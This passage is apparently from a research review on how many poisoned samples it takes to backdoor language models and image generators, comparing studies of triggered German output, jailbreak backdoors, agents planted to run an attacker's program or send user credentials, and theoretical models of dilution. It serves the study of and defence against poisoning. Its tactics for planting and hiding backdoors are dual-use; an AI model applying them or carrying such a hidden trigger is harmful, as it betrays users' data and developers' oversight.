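
The paper describes b as the number of poison samples, but the values match its curves only if b counts batches full of poison. The formula then gives about 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, so the formula's exact shape shouldn't be taken too seriously.

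The checkpoint test, like the updates to pretrained image generators, no longer included the earlier data in the training mix. It therefore can't show what happens when a model trains on clean text and poison together, so the runs with mixed batches are better evidence on dilution.

Souly and colleagues filled 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch with poisoned samples, and placed such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. At higher densities, the model needed more poisoned samples to reach the same success rate. For a given density, the spacing of the batches hardly affected the number needed.

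They suggest that this is because the model has to take a certain number of training steps that include poison. In each step, the training program averages the corrections from the whole batch and adjusts the model once. A hundred poison samples in one batch therefore contribute to only one adjustment, while the same samples spread over a hundred batches contribute to a hundred, each calculated from the model's latest state. Poison samples in the same batch all push the model in the same direction, but the usual training methods limit how far one step can move it, so a batch packed with poison doesn't have a proportionally larger effect.

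This may help explain why four full batches, or about 4,100 samples, took the German backdoor to roughly 90%, while 250 scattered documents were enough for gibberish. The behaviours and models also differ, so packing is probably not the whole reason. A realistic attack would almost always spread the poison thinly. A few hundred documents scattered through a web-scale dataset would mostly land in separate batches, so the number of poisoned documents would be nearly the same as the number of poisoned steps.

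### Opinions without a trigger

All of these language-model results come from simple behaviours in models of at most 13 billion parameters. The measurements were also taken before post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In the paper's small tests, alignment training nearly removed the German backdoor from Pythia. No study published in 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment on a larger model, but two studies from that year tried more complicated behaviours in smaller models.

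Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions with no trigger, such as a preference for Citroën over Renault. They pretrained models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52–55% of the time.

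Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, but some of their runs happen to contain similar amounts of poison in datasets of very different sizes. The table compares pairs of such runs before any fine-tuning. The token counts are calculated from the model sizes and poison fractions, and the effects are in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

| Poison tokens | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
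|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000–600,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | +11.2 |
| about 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 5–6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | +18.7 |

The larger model in each pair trained on roughly nine to eleven times as much text, yet the effects are fairly close. When the models instead had equal shares of poison, the effect at the lowest dose was 3.0 points in the 65-million-parameter model and 11.1 points in the 709-million-parameter one. The amount of poison therefore predicts the effect better than its share of the training set does.

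The bottom two rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because the effect levels off at about 20 points and any large dose would reach that level. In the two rows where the effect stays below that level, the larger model shows a slightly stronger effect in one and a clearly weaker effect in the other. No run changes the dataset while keeping the model the same, so larger models may be making up for some dilution here too.

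### When 250 documents are not enough

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours, such as malicious actions by an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer), would need more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoored agent was supposed to download and run an attacker's program whenever the trigger appeared.

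One trigger was a rare string in material that the agent reads while working. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could appear naturally in a user's request. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. This gives a higher success rate than a single attempt would, but an attacker may get many chances against a widely used agent.

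With 250 documents, the success rate was 0% in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes and both triggers. The results for the rare string, after all post-training, were as follows:

| Poison documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
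| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The shortness of these documents doesn't explain the failures. Each had about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. But the 2,500 documents had about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250, and still had almost no effect.

A much larger dose, 0.1% of the training tokens or about 500,000 documents, did work. The largest model produced the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. In these main experiments, Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for all three model sizes, so each model saw the same amount of poison and clean text. The success rate with the file path still rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. This is direct evidence that larger models can learn more from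 the same dose, at least for this behaviour.

The attack could need so many documents because the agent must produce a working command in situations unlike the poison documents, or because this behaviour must survive several rounds of clean post-training. Measuring the models straight after pretraining doesn't separate the two causes, because a base model hasn't yet learned the conversation format in which the agent receives its tasks.

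The results also don't show whether this attack needs a fixed count or a fixed share of poisoned documents. In the 50,000-document row, the poison fraction falls from 0.07% to 0.025% to 0.01% as the models and datasets grow, but the success rate rises and then falls, which fits neither rule. Each entry comes from a single run, so variation between runs could easily hide a trend. At the 0.1% dose, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with different seeds had success rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

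*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool calls planted during fine-tuning, found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share, but that nothing worked below 750 examples. An equivalent test for agent backdoors planted in pretraining would keep the model and the number of poisoned documents fixed, vary the amount of clean text, and repeat each run with several seeds. Until someone runs this test, 250 is best treated as the number needed for one simple behaviour, and the number needed for harder behaviours may grow with the dataset.

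## Planting a trigger in fine-tuning and what changes the number

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can keep the same model, fix the number of poison samples and vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold. When Souly and colleagues did this with two models, the number of poison samples needed to plant the trigger hardly changed. That number changed much more with the learning rate, and other studies have found that it also depends on the trigger and the planted behaviour.

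### A hundredfold more clean data

One of the two models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that normally refuses harmful requests. The backdoor was meant to make it comply when a trigger phrase followed the request. The fine-tuning data contained ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poison samples, which paired a harmful request and the trigger with a harmful answer. Souly and colleagues trained the model for one pass over datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with five runs per setting. For a given number of poison samples, the attack success rate was about the same whatever the dataset's size.

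The backdoor was also well hidden. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. When the request contained a similar but incorrect trigger, the model refused 93% of the time.

However, the training data always contained as many refusals as poison samples, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned in every run and only the number of ordinary instructions increased. The results show that ordinary instructions do little to dilute this backdoor, but they do not show whether many extra refusals would.

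The other main experiment, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, is a better test of this. The clean examples were English questions with English answers, and the poison samples were questions from the same collection with the trigger added and the answer in German. Each clean example therefore showed the model doing the same task in the normal way. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poison samples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

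If k ∝ N^β, an increase in k from 50 to 90 as the dataset grows a hundredfold would make β about 0.13. This is the largest β that the reported range allows, and it is below the limit of 0.24 from the pretraining runs. The evidence at 100,000 examples is a little weak, because most settings of that size had only one run. The clean questions were also much less varied than pretraining text.

All these figures are for poison scattered at random through the data, and they change if the poison comes early or late in training.

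### The learning rate matters more than the clean data

OpenAI's service lets users scale the learning rate, or step size, with a multiplier. Souly and colleagues set it to 2 for the runs above, then varied it between 1 and 16 on datasets of 1,000 examples. The attack needed 90 poison samples to exceed 80% success at a multiplier of 1, but only 20 at a multiplier of 16.

Cutting the learning rate sixteenfold thus raised the required number of poisoned samples 4.5-fold, while a hundredfold change in the amount of data changed it by less than twofold. Llama also required more poisoned samples at lower learning rates. This makes sense if the model trains on each poisoned sample only once, because a higher learning rate makes that single update larger. The required number rose by a smaller factor than the learning rate fell, though. If the two had changed in proportion, the attack would have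 needed 320 samples at the lowest learning rate, sixteen times as many as at the highest.

The number of poison samples an attack needs is therefore constant only for a given training setup. Developers may change the learning rate when they change the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset could make an attack easier or harder even if the extra clean examples had no effect of their own.

### A formula with two logarithms

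Souly and colleagues used a computer search to find simple formulas that fit their results. For the Llama runs, it found

success rate ≈ 0.86 · N^(−0.86^k),

where N is the total number of examples and k is the poison count. Without poison, the exponent is −1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each added poison sample shrinks the exponent by 14%, so N^(−0.86^k) approaches 1 and the success rate approaches 86%.

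Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for k gives

k = ln( ln N / ln(0.86/0.80) ) / ln(1/0.86).

The dataset size sits inside two logarithms, so k grows extremely slowly, in proportion to log log N. Squaring the size of the dataset, say from 1,000 examples to a million, doubles ln N and adds only about five poison samples. The formula for the GPT-3.5 language-switch runs, (2/N)^(0.9^k), behaves similarly. The two give these poison counts for 80% success:

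| Total examples | Llama formula | GPT-3.5 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 37 |

The GPT-3.5 figures are well below the 50 to 90 samples that Souly and colleagues report from the actual runs. The Llama formula can never exceed 86%, but the model with 100 poison samples reached 96%. These gaps are hard to reconcile with the average error of under one percentage point that the paper gives for both formulas.

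Souly and colleagues' warning about the Pythia formula also applies to these two, and they add that small changes to the data can lead the search to a different formula. They also describe a rule of choosing the simplest accurate formula that includes the dataset size, N, although the Pythia formula doesn't include it. The Llama formula may therefore include N partly because of that rule. The data support very slow growth in the number of poison samples needed, but they don't establish that the growth follows log log N, or even that the number grows at all.

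### From fifty samples to a thousand

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold with poisoned samples that contained no harmful answers. They added a trigger word to harmful requests and gave the single word "Sure" as the answer. About 50 of these samples were enough to make Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters answer "Sure" to nearly every triggered request, and usually continue with harmful text. The threshold stayed at about 50 as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

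GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to answer "Sure" after about 50 samples, but it stopped after that word, so its rate of harmful answers was close to zero. Whether 50 samples count as a successful attack on this model depends on whether one measures "Sure" replies or harmful answers.

When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones, the threshold for "Sure" rose to about 150 examples. Even then, the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered harmful requests. The trigger and the planted reply were the same as before, so the content of the examples alone can triple the required number.

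Planting a hidden action took far more poison in *SilentCall*, which fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. The researchers trained 161 models with 25 to 3,181 poison samples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a run as successful if the agent sent the credentials for at least 90% of triggered requests. Success required at least 750 poison samples, even when poison made up 49% of the data, and became common at about 1,000.

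The number may be higher because the trigger was harder to pick out. Each poisoned conversation had a clean copy that differed only in the year and the added command, whereas a rare word stands out from everything else in the training data. It may also be higher because the agent had to produce an exact command, not just one word or a switch to another language. No experiment in the study separates these two possible causes.

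The results by share are less clear than the paper suggests. It reports no steady trend in success as the share of poison rises, but the proportion of successful runs goes from 0 of 18 at the lowest shares to 4 of 4 at the highest. The only dip, from 22 of 48 to 6 of 17, is small enough to be chance. Success would rise this way even if only the number of poison samples mattered, because runs with a larger share of poison usually had more poison samples. The failures at a 49% share are stronger evidence that success depends on the number, since many runs with a smaller share but more poison samples succeeded. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

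The threshold was not sharp either. Four runs used the same 2,000 poison samples and 2,386 clean ones and differed only in their random seed, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The share did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the successful runs in which poison samples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 produced the malicious command on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poison samples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor therefore needs enough poison samples to plant it and at least as many clean ones to keep it from activating without its trigger. Clean data can also help the attacker in other ways. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that works only when mixed with similar clean examples.

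### Triggers that are harder to learn

A model with a working backdoor has learned a rule that separates triggered inputs from all others. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that planting the backdoor therefore takes at least as many examples as learning the rule. Checking for a single rare string is about the simplest such rule, so the small numbers of poisoned samples measured for rare-string triggers may not apply to other triggers.

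Kaneko tested this with triggers made of one to ten strings, all of which had to be present. The training data included near misses that contained only some of the strings, so the model had to learn the whole combination. Kaneko fine-tuned models on samples of 30 to 10,000 examples, including both triggered inputs and near misses, and recorded the smallest sample that brought the error on new inputs down to 5%. The attack needed more examples when the trigger had more strings. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the poison counts above because they include the near misses. But an attacker would probably have to supply the near misses too, because ordinary data would rarely contain several of the strings together.

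A complicated trigger is also harder for a defender to recover. Kaneko had a defender try to reconstruct the rule from examples labelled by the backdoored model. When the rule involved ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

In another of Kaneko's experiments, models needed thousands of triggered examples to learn a rule that is simple to state. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position, which the models had to work out from the examples. Guessing would give 50% accuracy at telling triggered lists from others. Averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy was 51% with 10 triggered examples, 57% with 100, 76% with 1,000 and 90% with 10,000.

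With a harder rule, even 10,000 triggered examples had no effect. This rule multiplied each number in a list by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The models memorised examples without learning the rule. They separated the triggered and untriggered lists they had trained on with 82–87% accuracy, but did no better than guessing on new lists. Kaneko proves more generally that if no efficient method can learn a rule from labelled examples, no efficient attack can plant it through the labels of poisoned data.

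Triggers based on the form of a text fall in between. With 10,000 triggered examples, a trigger based on sentence structure worked 84% of the time and one based on writing style worked 76% of the time. The model trained with the style trigger also showed the planted behaviour on 18% of texts that lacked the trigger.

### The 5% figure for human feedback

Some results for later stages of training are still reported as percentages. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who adds a trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better.

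Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons before the backdoor carried over to language models of up to 13 billion parameters. In the last stage of training, the attacker no longer chooses the answers, so the corrupted reward model can reinforce harmful ones only if the language model happens to write them.

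The 5% result doesn't show whether the number or the share matters, because Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset, which had 42,537 comparisons. Five percent of that is about 2,100, so the results fit a fixed number of 2,100 as well as a fixed share of 5%. The attack needed less poison when the models trained for more passes over the data, which suggests that how many times the model trains on each poisoned request also matters. If so, the effect of adding clean comparisons may depend on how the developer sets the length of training. Adding them doesn't change how often each poisoned request appears over a fixed number of complete passes, but over a fixed number of steps each one appears less often, so the share would matter.

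The figure also depends on which comparisons the attacker poisons. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the same dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Random poisoning again required 4–5% of the data, but about 0.5% was enough when they poisoned the comparisons with the most influence on training. In one test of a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated how harmful the triggered answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the average was 3.42 with 0.5% of the data poisoned by selection and 2.93 with 5% poisoned at random.

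An outside annotator might find this selection difficult, because it requires a model already trained on the clean data. The best choices also differed between models, and those for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two. Still, a tenfold difference on the same dataset means 5% can't be a general threshold for preference training.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried reversing preferences without a trigger, to make the model more harmful on every request. This took far more poison, and the experiments used poison fractions as high as 25% and 50%. Even randomly chosen poison with a trigger worked better than selected poison without one.

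## Why clean data opposes some poisons and not others

Clean pictures of dogs counteract a poison that targets the concept "dog", but clean documents almost never contain a backdoor's rare trigger, so they can't counteract the backdoor. This is probably the main reason that adding clean data makes concept poisoning harder but makes trigger backdoors barely harder. A model with two adjustable weights shows how this explanation works and where it could fail.

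### A model with two weights

Suppose a model outputs a single number, where −1 stands for correct behaviour and +1 for the behaviour an attacker wants. The attacker picks a string, which could be a common word or a run of random characters. The output is w for inputs without the string and w + t for inputs with it. Training picks the w and t that minimise

L = ½(w² + t²) + C Σ (output − target)².

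The sum runs over all training samples. The first term is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and C sets how much each sample counts relative to that penalty.

Most clean samples lack the string. If there are plenty of them, they hold w close to −1, but they have no effect on t, which plays no part in their outputs. Only samples that contain the string affect t. The m clean ones among them fit best at t = 0, and the k poison samples fit best at t = 2. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

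t = 4Ck / (1 + 2C(m + k)).

The model shows the attacker's behaviour when w + t is above zero, which means t > 1, or

k > m + 1/(2C).

The attacker has to outnumber the clean samples that contain the string, and then supply a fixed number more to overcome the penalty. The total size of the dataset doesn't appear. With C = 0.01 the fixed number is 50, and the requirement looks like this:

| Clean samples | String in no clean sample | String in 1 of 10,000 | String in 1 of 100 |
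|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 50 | about 51 | about 150 |
| 1 million | about 50 | about 150 | about 10,050 |
| 100 million | about 50 | about 10,050 | about 1,000,050 |

The right-hand column behaves like "dog" and the left-hand column like a rare trigger. In the middle column, an uncommon string seems to need a constant number of poisoned samples while the dataset is small, and a constant share once the dataset is large. So if an experiment finds that the required number stays constant over a limited range of dataset sizes, that result can't be extended indefinitely unless the trigger is absent from the clean data.

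The two-weight model's algebra is simple, but applying it to large networks is an inference. The model fits the fine-tuning runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, where a hundredfold increase in clean questions without the trigger barely changed the number of poison samples needed. It also fits Nightshade's finding that the number needed grows linearly with the number of clean samples of the concept, but it gets the slope wrong. The model requires more than one poison sample per clean sample of the concept, whereas the measured ratio was 2%, so each optimised poison sample would need to have the effect of about 50 clean pictures.

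Clean data seems to have done little to oppose the brand opinions that Graf and colleagues planted, since the clean models had almost no preference between the brands compared. The opinions had no trigger, and ordinary text mentions Citroën and Renault often, but m should count only the clean samples that contradict the poison, and few documents say that Renault is better than Citroën. This would explain why the amount of poison predicted the effect better than its share did.

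### Where the constant comes from

The number 1/(2C) stays fixed only because the penalty doesn't grow with the dataset. Many theoretical papers instead average the error over all N samples and add a penalty of constant strength λ. In the two-weight model, this means setting C = 1/(λN), so 1/(2C) becomes λN/2. The attacker then needs a fixed share of the data even if no clean sample contains the trigger. Whether a theory predicts a count or a share can therefore depend on how it scales the error and the penalty.

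Pretraining is closer to the version with a constant count. It adjusts the weights in small steps and usually processes most documents only once or a few times. In the two-weight model, suppose each poison sample closes a fraction η of the remaining gap between t and 2, while clean samples without the string don't change t and keep w near −1. Then t passes 1 after about 0.69/η poison samples (69 if η = 0.01), however many clean samples lie between them.

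This version overstates the effect of the learning rate. It predicts that cutting the rate sixteenfold would require sixteen times as many poison samples, but Souly and colleagues measured an increase of 4.5 times.

It also leaves out weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With weight decay, t shrinks a little during the clean steps, and shrinks more if the poison samples are further apart. Very large datasets could therefore still dilute the poison somewhat, even if no clean document contains the trigger. The pretraining experiments showed no clear sign of this, but their poison samples may have been too close together to show it.

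### One poison sample in an unused direction

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove a similar result for linear classifiers. They treat each input as a point in a space with many dimensions and the trigger as a direction in that space. A direction is unused if every clean input has the value zero along it, as with a pixel that is black in every picture. In that case, one poison sample is enough if its strength r, its distance from zero along the trigger direction, satisfies

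r > 1/√C.

As in the two-weight model, the training loss adds up the errors of all samples, and the number of clean samples n doesn't appear. The poisoned classifier gives exactly the same answers on clean inputs as one trained without the poison, because it splits into two perpendicular parts and clean inputs involve only one of them. This matches the finding that backdoored language models write normally without the trigger.

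If clean inputs do have some component along the trigger, the sufficient strength becomes

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where R is the greatest length of a clean input and τ limits how closely any clean input lines up with the trigger. With R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.01, the bound is about 10 for a thousand clean samples and about 100 for ten thousand, compared with 1 in an unused direction. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for every clean sample pulling against the poison at once. On real datasets, Peinemann and colleagues found that much weaker poison samples also worked every time.

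The theorem needs only one poison sample because it lets the attacker make that sample as strong as necessary. For k identical poison samples in an unused direction, the same loss gives the condition kr² > 1/C, so the attacker can replace one very strong sample with many weak ones. There is no obvious way to make a trigger string in an ordinary document ten times stronger. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one document can backdoor a language model, and a text attacker probably needs many.

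The extension to neural networks needs more assumptions. The network must have very wide layers, its weights must stay close to their random starting values, and the attacker must know the size of the training set and how sensitive the trained network is near the poison sample. The required strength in this theorem still depends on n, and the proof that it does not depend on n covers only linear models.

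### Theories that start from the share

Other theoretical work takes the share of poison as given and then asks how well the attack does. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, bound the model's error on inputs with the trigger. When clean data don't vary at all along the trigger, the bound is roughly

error on triggered inputs ≤ (1/ρ) × error on the poisoned training distribution,

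where ρ is the poison fraction in samples. They prove that in such a direction even a tiny trigger succeeds as the dataset grows, provided ρ stays fixed. They leave open what happens when ρ shrinks towards zero, which is what a fixed poison count in a growing dataset would mean.

Their bound suggests a possible answer. Suppose the error on the training distribution falls as n^(−γ) with n training samples. Putting ρ = k/n into the bound gives n^(1−γ)/k, so keeping the bound constant as n grows requires k ∝ n^(1−γ). In the notation used for growing datasets, β = 1 − γ. If a simple model's error falls as 1/n, the attacker would need a constant number of poisoned samples. If the model learns more slowly, that number would grow, but less than proportionally to n. This applies the theorem outside the case it covers. The bound is also only an upper limit on the attacker's error, so a large value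 doesn't mean that the attack fails. Peinemann and colleagues point out that for a single poison sample the factor of n can make the bound useless.

Large models have so many parameters that assuming far more data than dimensions may be misleading. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) let the number of samples and the number of dimensions grow together, with poison at a fixed share φ. They calculate how far the trained weights point along the trigger, which determines how well the attack works. For squared error, a small share and a trigger along one of the natural axes of the data, their formula makes this alignment proportional to

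φ / (λ + b s²),

where s² is the variance of the clean data along the trigger and b is a positive number that depends on the rest of the problem. Variation in the clean data has the same effect as a larger penalty. The most damaging trigger therefore lies where clean data vary least, and Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in an image classifier, ResNet-18, with 5% of its training data poisoned.

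With λ fixed, the share matters even when s² is zero. But if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it effectively does when the loss sums errors instead of averaging them, the alignment in an unused direction depends on the poison count, φn. In a direction with clean variation, b s² stays constant, so the share still matters. These results for a shrinking λ are an extrapolation, since the theorem doesn't cover that case, but they agree with the two-weight model.

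If the test-time trigger stays fixed, strengthening the training trigger helps the attack only up to a point. Beyond that, the poison samples are so easy to classify that the model needs only a small weight along the trigger to fit them. The one-poison attack avoids this problem because its attacker can also strengthen the trigger at test time.

### Does feature learning explain the constant count?

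Seddik and Seddik (2026) address the 250-document result directly in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* They compare a linear classifier with a single artificial neuron that can also respond to the square of a feature it has learned. For each, they work out how strong a trigger must be to reach a chosen attack success rate when the attacker has poisoned a fraction π of one class:

- without feature learning, strength ∝ π^(−1/2);
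- with feature learning, strength ∝ π^(−1/4).

Poisoning turns the squared response into a trigger detector. The detector's output grows quickly with trigger strength, so a weaker trigger is enough. In one comparison based on MNIST handwritten digits, with 1% of the class poisoned and the same trigger strength, the attack worked 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.

Seddik and Seddik's formulas don't produce a near-constant count, although the paper calls this the theoretical counterpart of one. If a dataset grows a hundredfold and the poison count stays the same, the poisoned share π falls a hundredfold, and the trigger must become ten times stronger without feature learning or about three times stronger with it. If the trigger can't change, the attacker needs a fixed share.

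The likely reason is that their clean data vary in every direction, so some of that variation always opposes the trigger. In the experiments, they even placed the trigger where the data varied most. However, their formulas allow the required strength to fall towards zero as the clean variation along the trigger disappears, which agrees with the other theories. Their analysis adds a reason why networks that learn their own features may be easier to backdoor than linear theory suggests, but it doesn't explain why the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant.

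### When the poison affects every input

Poisoning that degrades the whole model is the opposite extreme from a rare trigger. If the poison samples in the two-weight model look just like clean ones, with no special string, the weight t drops out and w settles near the average target, −1 + 2ε, where ε is the poison fraction. Every clean sample pulls w back toward −1, so the damage depends on the poison's share of the training set. The squared error on clean inputs rises with the square of that share, from about zero to 4ε².

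Halder and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove that a smooth loss gives an exponent of a = 2 in their perplexity law, Δ ≈ C ε^a, where C is a fitted constant unrelated to the C in the two-weight model. Mixing in a small fraction ε of poison moves the weights away from the minimum on clean data by a distance proportional to ε. The loss is flat at its minimum, like the bottom of a bowl, so this small movement raises it only in proportion to the square of the distance, and therefore to ε².

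Their pretrained language models, with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, didn't follow the square. Halder and colleagues think heavy tails may be responsible. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme cases are rare but common enough to matter a great deal. Suppose that training limits the influence of such cases with a cut-off T. A higher cut-off keeps more of the useful information in rare clean examples, and the error from discarding the rest falls as T^(−b). But it also gives the poison more influence, which grows as εT^g. The two effects balance when T is proportional to ε^(−1/(b+g)). Both are then proportional to ε^(b/(b+g)), and squaring this gives

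a = 2b / (b + g).

If the tails are light, b is very large and a returns to 2. With heavy tails, a is smaller and may not be a whole number. For example, if b and g are equal, a is 1, and cutting the poison fraction tenfold reduces the damage tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified regression model exactly, and found that the exponent a depends on the amount of clean data per feature. For one choice of tail, a is 1 when every feature has plenty of clean samples and 0.5 when each has only a few. With plenty of samples, averaging reduces the poison to a small error across all features. With only a few, a single poison sample can dominate a feature, and ε determines how many features this happens to. Having few clean samples per feature resembles concept sparsity in image datasets.

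The connection to real language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues propose that the length of training acts as the cut-off, because short training leaves some directions in the model barely learned. They found signs of the heavy tail this requires in a model with 168 million parameters, but they present the rest as a hypothesis. A simpler effect may also contribute, since each poisoned model trained on as many tokens as its clean counterpart and therefore saw less clean text. This alone could raise perplexity roughly in proportion to the poison fraction.

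The runs also don't test count against share directly, because they don't hold the number of poison samples fixed while varying the amount of clean text. The case that share matters rests mostly on the theory. If the theory is right, adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison protects overall quality, though it protects less when *a* is small.

### How 250 concepts ruined an image generator

Shan and colleagues damaged SDXL's pictures in general by poisoning many concepts at once, using 100 poisoned samples for each. The table lists the results with the poison's share of the data, counting the update's 100,000 clean pairs. The alignment score measures how well pictures match their prompts. FID measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, so a lower FID is better.

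| Poisoned concepts | Poison samples | Share of the update | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |

A model that outputs random noise scores 0.20 and 49.4, so the last row is close to total failure. Each attack uses only a hundred samples per concept, but 250 attacks together make up a fifth of the update. The older literature on classifiers gave about the same share for indiscriminate attacks. The paper's appendix says the update contained only 50,000 clean pairs, which would make the share a third.

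One concept's 100 samples are about 0.1% of the update, which is enough to change what the model draws for that concept but too little to have much effect on the features that all pictures share. When hundreds of concepts are poisoned, the samples point to different substitutes, but in all of them the picture's features don't match the caption. Shan and colleagues suggest that this mismatch makes it harder for the model to learn how text relates to images and corrupts the cross-attention layers. They didn't test this explanation further.

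Neither the required share nor the required number of samples was the same in every setting. For the model trained from scratch on a million pairs, similar damage took 500 poisoned concepts, or 50,000 samples, which is just under 5% of the data. The clean dataset was ten times larger than in the SDXL update, and the attack needed twice as many samples. However, SDXL had already been trained on years' worth of collected images, and the two models had different architectures, so we can't tell from this comparison how the requirement grows with the dataset.

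### Larger models may hide some dilution

Larger models learn faster, which the two-weight model represents with a larger C. This reduces the fixed number 1/(2C) but leaves m unchanged. A larger model should therefore need fewer poison samples for a rare trigger. For a common concept, it should need about the same share as a small model, because it also learns more from the clean pictures. No experiment covered here tests this prediction for concepts.

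There is evidence that model size matters for other kinds of poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2025) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. The agent backdoors of Hu and colleagues also worked far more often in larger models trained on the same data. The pattern is mixed for damage to general quality. Halder and colleagues found that both C and a in their power law increased with model size, so a larger model would lose more quality at high poison fractions, but the damage would fade faster as the fraction fell.

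The confusion between model size and dilution can be written as a formula. Suppose the required count follows

k ∝ N^β P^(−s),

where P is the number of parameters and s describes how much size helps the attacker. In Chinchilla-optimal training, N is proportional to P, so an experiment that follows this rule measures only the difference β − s.

Souly and colleagues also changed the data while keeping the model the same, which isolates β and limits it to at most about 0.33. Faster learning in the larger models could therefore have offset a less than threefold increase in the number of poisoned samples needed between the smallest and largest models, but not the 22-fold increase that a fixed share would require.

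## When added clean data strengthens the poison

In the experiments so far, clean data mixed in with the poison either weakened it or made little difference. Souly and colleagues, for example, found that the number of poisoned samples an attack needed stayed nearly constant as clean data was added. In November 2026, however, Clarke and colleagues reported that some of their poison samples did almost nothing alone but planted a backdoor when mixed with enough similar clean samples. They call this homeopathic learning, after the homeopaths' belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

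### Number lists that teach German

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that never mentions the trait. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer everything in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Each request gave the user's name as Michael, the trigger. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so the poison samples contained no German. The clean samples were lists from the same model without the German instruction, and their requests gave other names or none.

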